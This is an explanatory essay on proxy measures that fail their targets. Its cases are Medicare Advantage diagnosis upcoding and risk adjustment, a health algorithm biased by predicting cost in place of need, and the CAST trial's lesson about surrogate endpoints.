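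Even a correct code can lead to an overpayment, because CMS calculates its weights from ordinary Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose 100 people each cost $10,000 a year, and 20 of them have a disease that costs another $4,000. Ordinary Medicare records the disease in only ten of them. People with the code cost $14,000, and the 90 without it cost $10,444 on average, because ten of them also have the disease. CMS uses these two averages as its payments. Under ordinary Medicare's codes, the payments total $1,080,000, which is exactly what the 100 people cost. A private plan then takes over the same people and records the disease in all 20. It receives 80 × $10,444 + 20 × $14,000, or about $1,115,500, which is 3.3% more than they cost.

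CMS could eliminate this error by calculating the weights from private plans' own records, but MedPAC finds that those records are also incomplete because insurers do not report all the care their members receive.

Some of the extra codes do not reflect extra illness. MedPAC cites one study in which private plans reported obesity 96% more often than ordinary Medicare, and a middle stage of kidney disease 56% more often. Another study, which used laboratory results and medical records, found that diabetes was more common among private plan members but obesity and kidney disease were not. A third study followed patients whose doctors joined corporate practices. The patients' scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but they did not use more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks private plans by how heavily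 they code and finds that those that code most heavily less often provide the procedures and drugs that match their members' diagnoses.

Many of the extra codes come from health risk assessments and chart reviews. A health risk assessment is a review of a member's health at a yearly check-up or during a home visit that the insurer arranges. In a chart review, staff search old records for diagnoses missing from the bills. In 2022 assessments identified 17.1 million conditions, 5.7 million of which appeared in no other record of care that year. Chart reviews were the only source for another 9 million. MedPAC estimates that codes from these two sources alone brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, roughly half the total effect of coding. Some of these illnesses were surely real, but T is the cost of care, and an untreated illness adds little to it, at least in the short run.

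The government also alleges outright falsification. In August 2026 The Villages Health, a medical provider in Florida, agreed to a $541.5 million settlement of claims that it had invented diagnosis codes for private plans' members from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*; Rettino, 2026, *The Villages’ Medicare Advantage Saga Now Has a $541 Million Bill*). The company that formerly ran the provider is bankrupt (Rettino, 2026). A provider can gain from false codes because many insurers pay medical groups a share of the revenue they receive from Medicare.

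In September federal auditors found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). In October the insurer Independence Blue Cross agreed to pay $22.5 million over allegations that it had failed to withdraw inaccurate diagnosis codes (Gleeson, 2026, *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage inaccurate diagnoses allegations*).

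These three sums cover several years and total about $744 million, around 3% of what MedPAC expects coding to cost in 2026 alone. Enforcement can't recover the rest if much of it comes from true codes, and it may be too weak to deter false ones. An insurer that only has to return the $3,000 when caught loses nothing by submitting a false code. The False Claims Act allows the government to claim three times its loss from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim, but a false code is still profitable on average if the chance of having to pay is below one in three.

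### Choosing a rule with the response in mind

CMS might have designed a better rule by predicting how insurers would respond, a problem computer scientists call strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a decision rule. Before the Jury applies it, the Contestant may change its features from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′). If the better class is worth v, the Contestant changes x whenever v is greater than the cost of reaching that class. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features, so it must judge each possible rule by the results after people have responded to it.

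Suppose CMS pays an insurer an extra $3,000 for each member whose recorded severity of illness is at least 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The insurer can raise a member's recorded severity by one point for every $200 it spends on searching charts and ordering tests, so it will pay for a rise of up to 3,000 ÷ 200 = 15 points. If it has 100 members spread evenly over the scale, 40 have a true severity of at least 60, but it will claim the money for all 55 whose true severity is above 45.

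If CMS expects the insurer to exaggerate, it can set the cut-off at 75. The insurer can then lift members over it only if their true severity is at least 60, so the right 40 members qualify. The insurer still wastes an average of $1,500 on each of 15 members, as much as before. Those members now deserve the payment, but the insurer has to exaggerate their severity to get it.

The higher cut-off works less well when insurers exaggerate by different amounts. Suppose a second insurer has 100 similar members and never exaggerates. Under the cut-off of 75, it loses the payment for 15 members whose true severity is between 60 and 75. CMS misclassifies 15 of the 200 members at any cut-off from 60 to 75. At 60, all the errors are overpayments to the insurer that exaggerates. Raising the cut-off gradually replaces them with underpayments to the honest insurer, until at 75 all the errors are underpayments.

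CMS's uniform 5.9% cut has the same weakness. In 2024, 16% of Medicare Advantage members were with insurers that coded less heavily than the cut is meant to offset, so those insurers lost money from it. Eight other organisations coded more than 20% above ordinary Medicare, so the cut took back only part of their gain.

The best cut-off is easy to find for one feature, but with many features the search can be too hard for a computer. Hardt and colleagues found a fast method that comes close to the best rule for certain costs, roughly those that split into one part that depends on where a person starts and another that depends on where they end up. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless a common assumption in computer science is false, no fast method can in general find even a rule that small adjustments would not improve. CMS can change the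 costs instead of the rule. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the risk of an audit as a tool that the theory has neglected.

### Giving less weight to data that people can change

Medicare's payments rise gradually with the score, so CMS has to choose weights rather than a single cut-off. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik studied this choice in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022). They found that a decision-maker should commit in advance to giving manipulable data less weight than the data seem to justify.

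A simplified version shows why. Let T be a member's true sickness, measured from the average in standard deviations. The government pays βP, where β is the weight it puts on the reported score P. Insurers exaggerate more when the score brings in more money, so

P = T + β·g,

where g is an insurer's readiness to exaggerate. The government can subtract the average exaggeration from everyone's payment, so only the differences between insurers cause trouble. Suppose g also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to T. The gap between payment and true sickness is then

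βP − T = (β − 1)·T + β²·g,

and its average square is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| Weight β | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 (take the score at face value) | 1.00 |

In this example, taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. A statistician who repeatedly refitted the weight to the newest reports would end up at 0.68, because that weight best predicts T from P once insurers have responded to it. A weight of 0.59 is better still, because insurers then exaggerate less. But the government has to stay at 0.59 even though insurers' reports will then be fairly honest and a weight of 0.74 will fit them best. If it switches to 0.74, insurers will exaggerate more the following year.

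In 2015 Geruso recommended giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate, and V28 follows that principle. Private plans reported complications of diabetes far more often than ordinary Medicare did, so CMS now gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications. It also removed angina, a type of chest pain, which the heaviest coders reported 2.5 times as often as ordinary Medicare. In MedPAC's figures for 2024, the new formula lowered the effect of coding by 23 percentage points at the insurers that had coded most heavily and by less than 2 points at those that had coded less than ordinary Medicare, so it targets heavy coding better than the uniform cut does. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) also found large differences between insurers. On average, scores from 2021 were 5.8% lower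 under the new formula.

The drawback is that the score now measures real illness less accurately. An insurer gets no more for members who really have diabetes complications than for those with mild diabetes, so it has some reason to avoid the sicker members. CMS adjusts payments for risk to prevent this.

Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart analyse a similar problem in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, for predictions such as a lender's forecast of who will repay. The lender fits its model to records from before anyone knew the rule, but later applicants can change their features at a known cost. Suppose a feature has weight b in the score, and changing it by z costs ½kz². Applicants then change it by b/k, which raises their scores by b²/k. Since every score rises equally, the lender can subtract b²/k from each. With several features that cost the same to change, the total error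 from these changes is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, keeps this sum small to stop a model from fitting noise, so it also limits the error from manipulation.

If the cost of changing a feature depends on the percentage change instead, applicants with high values change them more, and the lender has to reduce the weight itself. Hennessy and Goodhart propose testing each candidate set of weights on clean records altered to reflect how each applicant would respond to those weights. Other researchers have tested a rule designed to withstand manipulation in a field experiment in Kenya. Hennessy and Goodhart also point out that manipulation uses real resources, as chart reviews do, so the rule that predicts best may not be best for society.

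### Gaming and improvement

The Jury in Hardt and colleagues' model tries to classify people by their original features and treats any change as a nuisance. This makes sense for a false diagnosis. But an insurer can also add a true diagnosis that a doctor left off the bill. Strictly speaking, this is gaming too, because it changes the recorded diagnoses (P) without changing how sick the patient is (T), yet it makes the score more accurate. Or the insurer can get the illness treated, which changes T. Checking for false statements isn't enough to tell these responses apart, since shipbuilders could meet the register's age rule with weak new hulls without falsifying anything.

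In Medicare Advantage, an insurer can raise a member's score by finding illness but never by improving the member's health. When a member recovers, the diagnosis code lapses and the payment falls. Insurers still have some reason to keep members well, because the payment is fixed for the year and they keep what they do not spend on care.

In 2020, Medicare resumed paying insurers more for members with dementia. Zissimopoulos, Joyce and Jacobson (2023), in *Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment*, note that this could encourage insurers to find cases that doctors had missed, but could also encourage exaggeration. Either would increase the number of diagnoses, so it is hard to tell from the number alone which has happened. A regulator would learn more by checking whether the newly diagnosed people later receive dementia care.

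Designing a rule that encourages improvement also requires solving a problem of causal inference, as John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). The designer has to know what causes what, whereas an actuary can set a price using an unexplained correlation.

CMS has started to consider where a code comes from. For 2027, its *CY 2027 Rate Announcement* excludes diagnoses from chart reviews that have no link to a record of care, except for members who switch insurers. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, supported limits on these reviews in its *Detailed Comments on CY 2027 Advance Notice* (2026) but objected to the combined loss of funding from all the proposed changes. CMS dropped its plan to update the formula with newer data. According to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*, it will keep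 the 5.9% cut and a formula built from ordinary Medicare's 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending.

Insurers can respond to the new exclusion by arranging a visit at which a doctor records the diagnosis again. The visit may lead to treatment if the member has the disease, but otherwise it only raises the cost of obtaining a false code.

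## Medical spending as a stand-in for medical need

Medicare pays private insurers according to what a member's care is likely to cost, so cost is the true variable there. American health systems also forecast patients' costs, but to decide who needs extra help. For that purpose, cost is only an outcome proxy. The best-known failure of this proxy occurred even though the forecasts were accurate and nobody inflated codes or otherwise gamed the system.

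Care management programmes give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used, which they did not name, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to forecast the patient's total medical costs for the coming year. The hospital they worked with automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

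### Why cost looked like a good choice

Insurers already record costs, in the same unit for every disease, and sicker patients generally cost more. Need is much vaguer, which *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) gives as part of the reason for using cost. The programmes also aim partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most seem to offer the largest savings. Cost was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

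### What the researchers found

The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each patient's score with the patient's health in the year the score was meant to forecast. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions in the medical record.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

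The score, however, predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The difference in health arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker, but they cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

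Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poor patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even if they have insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) found a similar bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey, so the pattern was not limited to one hospital.

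To show how the gap affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patient to be removed was as ill as the next to be added. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The well-known second figure measures the size of the gap. It does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used patients' health in the coming year, which nobody knows when choosing them, and gave no places to sick white patients below the cut-off.

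### An accurate forecast of the wrong outcome

A score is calibrated for an outcome if Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome. Suppose that spending equals need multiplied by a rate, a_B for Black patients and a_W for white patients. If the score is calibrated for spending, then at any given score

a_B × average need of Black patients = a_W × average need of white patients,

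so Black patients are sicker by a factor of a_W/a_B. If the health system spends 20% less on each unit of Black patients' need, Black patients will be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as sick as white patients with the same score. This is close to what the researchers found. As long as the two rates differ, no score can be calibrated for both spending and need.

The same thing can happen among individuals. Four hypothetical patients compete for two places on a programme. Each chronic condition creates the same amount of need. Ann and Dan live far from the hospital and get less treatment for each condition than the other two.

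| Patient | Active conditions | Spending per condition | Cost next year | Rank by cost | Rank by need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | $1,500 | $9,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | $2,500 | $12,500 | 1 | 2 |
| Carol | 4 | $2,500 | $10,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Dan | 3 | $1,500 | $4,500 | 4 | 4 |

An algorithm that forecasts every cost to the dollar gives the places to Ben and Carol and leaves out Ann, the sickest of the four. An auditor who compares its forecasts with the bills will find no errors.

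Suppose a cruder algorithm uses only the number of conditions each patient has. The straight line that best fits these costs rises by $1,600 per condition. Its predictions are off by $2,250 on average, but it correctly ranks Ann and Ben first because it does not use information about who lives far away.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose an analyst trains a model to predict a proxy P and then adds another input, such as distance from the hospital. If T and P are on the same scale, the model's average squared error in predicting T changes by

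V − 2C.

Here V is the variance the new input creates in forecasts among patients who otherwise look the same, and C is the covariance of those forecasts with T among the same patients. If P were T plus random noise, C would equal V, and the new input would reduce the error by V. But if C is less than half of V, the new input makes the model better at predicting P and worse at predicting T. In the invented example, C is zero because the number of conditions already determines need.

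The 2023 preprint *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* compares a simple and a complex model, both trained to predict cost, on data from Obermeyer and colleagues. The test was how well each model identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model, which left out some inputs, selected patients more accurately and more equitably.

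A more accurate forecast of medical costs can place more Black and Hispanic patients in the lowest-cost group. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes Franklin, a model built from the same kinds of data as Medicare's current formula. The correlation between patients' predicted and actual cost ranks was 0.61 for Franklin and 0.41 for the current formula. Franklin put 15.8% of Black patients and 22.9% of Hispanic patients in the tenth with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the current formula. Franklin's shares nearly match actual spending, since 16.0% of Black and 23.1% of Hispanic patients were in the tenth with the lowest actual costs.

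Shenfeld and colleagues designed Franklin to set payments, for which expected cost is the right outcome to predict. If a hospital used it to choose patients for extra care, its greater accuracy could make the selection worse. They warn that even a payment system could reinforce under-treatment if poorly designed, because members of minority groups tend to receive less care for the same level of clinical risk. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, published in August 2025, discusses payment formulas that aim to fit both marginalised groups and the whole population well. But if the formulas still predict spending, fitting a group that gets too little care more closely also reproduces the shortfall.

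### Changing the outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
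|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers describe the three models as performing similarly, apart from the racial makeup of the patients they select. That is roughly true for avoidable costs. But the group selected by the model trained on conditions had 41% more chronic illness than the group selected by the model trained on total cost, so the change improved the selection of patients in need as well as racial equity. The share of Black patients nearly doubled, though it stayed well below the simulated 46.5%.

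The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced predicted cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, and they planned to build on the result in a later version of the product.

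Doctors' judgement had corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. Home insurers can inspect an old roof before rejecting it, but a second check helps only if the reviewer measures something closer to the true variable.

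Obermeyer and his co-authors later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. The playbook advises people to look first at what an algorithm predicts, because an algorithm that predicts a biased outcome will be biased whatever its inputs. Removing race from the inputs had not prevented the bias here. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result qualifies this advice, since the choice of inputs can increase or reduce the harm when nobody has a better outcome to predict.

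### Rewarding A and predicting A

In his 1975 essay *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr gave the example of an insurer that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain when they receive too little but seldom when they receive too much, so new clerks soon learned to pay out when in doubt.

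*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) applies the idea to prediction. It argues that algorithms trained on badly measured proxies can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Kerr's clerks changed their behaviour because of the measure, and a supervisor could have noticed the overpayments. Nobody had to change their behaviour for the care-management algorithm to be biased, because spending was already a biased measure of need before anyone used it to choose patients. The usual check on a forecast would have missed this, since it would have compared predicted spending with actual spending.

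Boettger and Greer (1994) defend some of the organisations that Kerr called foolish. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argue that an organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that seems inconsistent can be sensible. Care management has two goals, helping sick patients and saving money, which could justify an index that includes both health and cost, such as the one the manufacturer tested. The argument is weaker for predicting total cost, because the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review suggests that these programmes do not reduce overall spending. They mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who cares only about savings should therefore predict avoidable cost, which would also have selected more Black patients.

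### Whether need can be measured any better

Some measures of medical need can be better than others, even though there is no agreed measure. A count of chronic conditions gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. But avoidable costs, chronic conditions and blood tests all showed the same problem with total cost.

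Recorded conditions are also proxies, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests a count of chronic conditions as an alternative to cost, but notes that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of having the disease in every racial group, with especially large errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

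This objection probably strengthens the original finding. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, then Black patients with 4.8 recorded conditions are even sicker than their records show. The Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94), so doctors had fewer routine chances to find their illnesses. But if the objection is right, a model trained on recorded conditions will still miss some need. It could also become vulnerable to inflated codes if anyone stood to gain from a patient's enrolment.

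A care programme should give its places to the patients who would benefit most. These may not be the sickest patients, some of whom may be too ill for a nurse's phone calls to make much difference. Health systems assume that patients with greater need will benefit more, so need is itself a proxy for benefit. A health system could test this assumption by offering places at random to patients with different levels of need and comparing how much each group improved.

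### How to validate an outcome measure

Psychologists have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as depression. They ask whether a measure has construct validity, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking this by comparing correlations. Scores for the same trait from two different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for two different traits from the same method.

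Comparing diagnosis codes with blood tests can help show whether the codes measure medical need. If the codes track patients' bills more closely than they track test results, they may be measuring contact with doctors more than sickness. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory data for a similar check, though such data exist only for patients who have been tested.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, developed a statistical test of discriminant validity, the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to capture something else instead. The analyst chooses one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the algorithm should not be predicting, recalibrates the score for each outcome, and compares the average prediction errors. The algorithm passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unwanted one.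 When Coston applied the test to university admissions, the algorithm passed with gender as the unwanted outcome, but the test could not establish that it predicted the acceptable outcomes better than race.

A hospital could use the test to check whether a score predicts who will have three or more active conditions better than it predicts who will be among the top spenders. An algorithm trained on cost would probably fail. Failure is inconclusive, however, because a valid algorithm can fail when there is too little data. An algorithm can also pass and still choose the wrong patients if every acceptable outcome is a poor measure of need.

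Clinicians now learn about the case as a standard warning. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide published in August 2026, uses it to explain why doctors should ask what outcome a model predicts. Practice may have changed less. In *Finding the Right Five Percent*, Bacaj (2026) writes that many methods of choosing patients still emphasise their past use of care. Bacaj is an executive at a health services company and has a commercial interest in criticising existing tools, but if the description is right, these methods may still miss the needs of patients who could not get to a doctor last year.

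## Irregular heartbeats as a stand-in for the risk of death

Extra heartbeats were a better proxy for the risk of death than medical spending was for need. They predicted death among people who had survived a heart attack, but problems began when doctors treated the extra heartbeats.

A heart attack leaves scarred muscle, and the lower chambers of a damaged heart often produce extra beats that the patient may not feel. Several large studies had linked frequent extra beats to a higher risk of death, regardless of how well the heart pumped, according to Maloney's (1989) editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. It was natural to infer that stopping the beats (P) would lower the risk of death (T), and two drugs, encainide and flecainide, stopped them well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for milder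 ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also widely used them to suppress extra beats that seemed harmless. Advertisements in medical journals played down the risk that the drugs could cause dangerous rhythms. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

### A trial that counted deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, records that 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. After a heart attack, the patients had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

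Each patient first tried the drugs openly, to find one that suppressed at least 80% of the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and a drug had worked for 1,727 of them, or 75% (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The researchers randomly assigned only these 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which. Since all of them had responded to a drug, a failure to suppress the beats could not explain a bad result.

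On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the deaths so far and found 56 among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) gives the final count after an average follow-up of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
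|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent.

The mechanism is still uncertain. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe one proposal, in which the drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. A signal that travels slowly around a scar may return to its starting point after the muscle there has recovered, and set off repeated beats. Poor blood supply or a build-up of the drug may also have contributed.

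After encainide and flecainide failed, the trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. Lane and Tinker also describe a trial of d-sotalol, which acts on the heart in a different way, in similar patients. That trial ended early after 5.0% of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

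Doctors could easily have missed the harm without a placebo group. In the placebo group, 3.9% of patients died within a year, a lower rate than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors (*Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, 1991). If doctors had compared the treated patients with the patients in those earlier studies, the drugs would have looked much safer than they were.

The result does not necessarily apply to other patients either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far when they stopped using flecainide for many heart conditions the trial never studied.

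### Predicting death and preventing it

Extra beats might predict death because they trigger the fatal rhythm, in which case suppressing them would save lives. Or scarred heart muscle might cause both the extra beats and the fatal rhythm. The beats would then predict death just as well, but suppressing them would not remove the scar or lower the death rate. In either case, a drug might also affect survival in other ways, for instance by slowing the heart's electrical signal.

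Researchers cannot distinguish these patterns using records of untreated patients, because all of them produce the same correlation between extra beats and deaths. The trial showed that the drugs also did harm in some way other than by suppressing extra beats, since neither preventing a trigger nor removing a harmless sign could have more than doubled the death rate. It did not show whether extra beats themselves kill, because suppressing them may have saved some patients while the drugs' other effects killed more. A treatment can also improve survival without acting through the proxy. Maloney notes that beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs, helped similar patients live longer, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats.

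A life insurer could have kept using extra beats to set premiums after the trial, because they still predicted death. But a doctor needs to know what happens to T when a treatment changes P. A correlation does not show this, just as the link between credit and claims does not show whether improving a credit score would lower claims.

### Prentice's criteria

In a medical trial, a proxy of this kind is called a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or sign that researchers use in place of how patients feel, function or survive. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects P is also a valid test of whether it affects T.

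*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out the usual version of the criteria:

1. The treatment affects T.
2. The treatment affects P.
3. T depends on P.
4. Among patients with the same P, the treatment makes no further difference to T.

If T is death, the last condition says that

chance of death given P and treatment = chance of death given P.

This condition requires P to capture the treatment's whole effect on T, so it fails if the treatment also affects T in a way that bypasses P. For example, a cancer drug may shrink tumours but also kill some patients through its side effects. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

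Prentice illustrated the difficulty with breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer has the same risk of dying whether or not she was screened.

A surrogate may also be valid for one treatment but not another. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

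Researchers use surrogates to avoid collecting data on T, but checking the fourth condition requires that data. In a common test, the analyst adjusts for P and checks whether the treatment's effect on T is no longer statistically significant. A small trial can pass this test because its estimates are imprecise, much as an insurer can pass an ordinary fairness test by supplying little data.

Even with plenty of data, comparing patients with the same P can mislead if P and T share a cause (*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*). Suppose two patients have few extra beats, one on placebo and the other on a drug. The patient on placebo probably has a fairly healthy heart, but the patient on the drug may have a badly scarred heart whose extra beats the drug is suppressing. If the patient on the drug is more likely to die, the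 drug will look harmful even if it only suppresses the beats.

### How a treatment can improve the proxy and still do harm

A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. The drug greatly reduces the number of patients with frequent extra beats, but through a separate mechanism it adds 4 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

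| Group | Patients with frequent extra beats | Patients with few extra beats | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 800, of whom 5% (40) die | 200, of whom 2% (4) die | 44 |
| Drug | 100, of whom 9% (9) die | 900, of whom 6% (54) die | 63 |

In both groups, patients with few extra beats are less likely to die. A researcher who counted only beats would apply the placebo group's death rates to the drug group and predict 100 × 5% + 900 × 2% = 23 deaths, about half as many as on placebo. But 63 patients in the drug group die. The drug prevents 21 deaths by suppressing the beats in 700 patients, but causes 40 through the other path.

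The paradox can occur even if the drug affects the risk of death only through extra beats. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients have sound hearts, in which extra beats are harmless, and 200 have scarred hearts, in which frequent extra beats raise the risk of death from 10% to 30%. A drug stops frequent beats in 400 patients with sound hearts and starts them in 50 with scarred hearts. The number of patients with frequent beats falls by 350, but the drug stopped them only in patients for whom they were harmless, and ten more people die.

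This is why *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that a surrogate can fail even if it is proven to affect the outcome on average.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Patients with a better P must do at least as well on T. The treatment must not worsen P anywhere across its range. At every level of P, treated patients must do at least as well on T as untreated ones. These conditions are easier to meet than Prentice's because they allow a treatment to help by other paths, as long as it does no net harm. But both invented drugs violate the last condition, and a trial that measures only P can't detect that.

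### What surrogates save, and when they work

Surrogates make trials smaller and quicker. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance, a trial needs roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups. Detecting a fall in deaths from 4% to 3% takes about 5,300 patients per group. Detecting a fall in the share with frequent extra beats from 80% to 60% takes about 80, and the answer may come within days. For a rare disease, the larger trial may be impossible. For a fatal one, patients may die while they wait for it.

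The best evidence for a surrogate comes from many trials of different treatments. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that researchers use these trials to measure how well a treatment's effect on P predicts its effect on T. Checking whether patients with a better P live longer is a different test, and extra heartbeats would have passed it. Researchers can also estimate the smallest improvement in P that makes an improvement in T likely.

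The FDA considers LDL cholesterol a validated surrogate, so it accepts a reduction in LDL as evidence that a drug will prevent heart attacks and similar events (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*).

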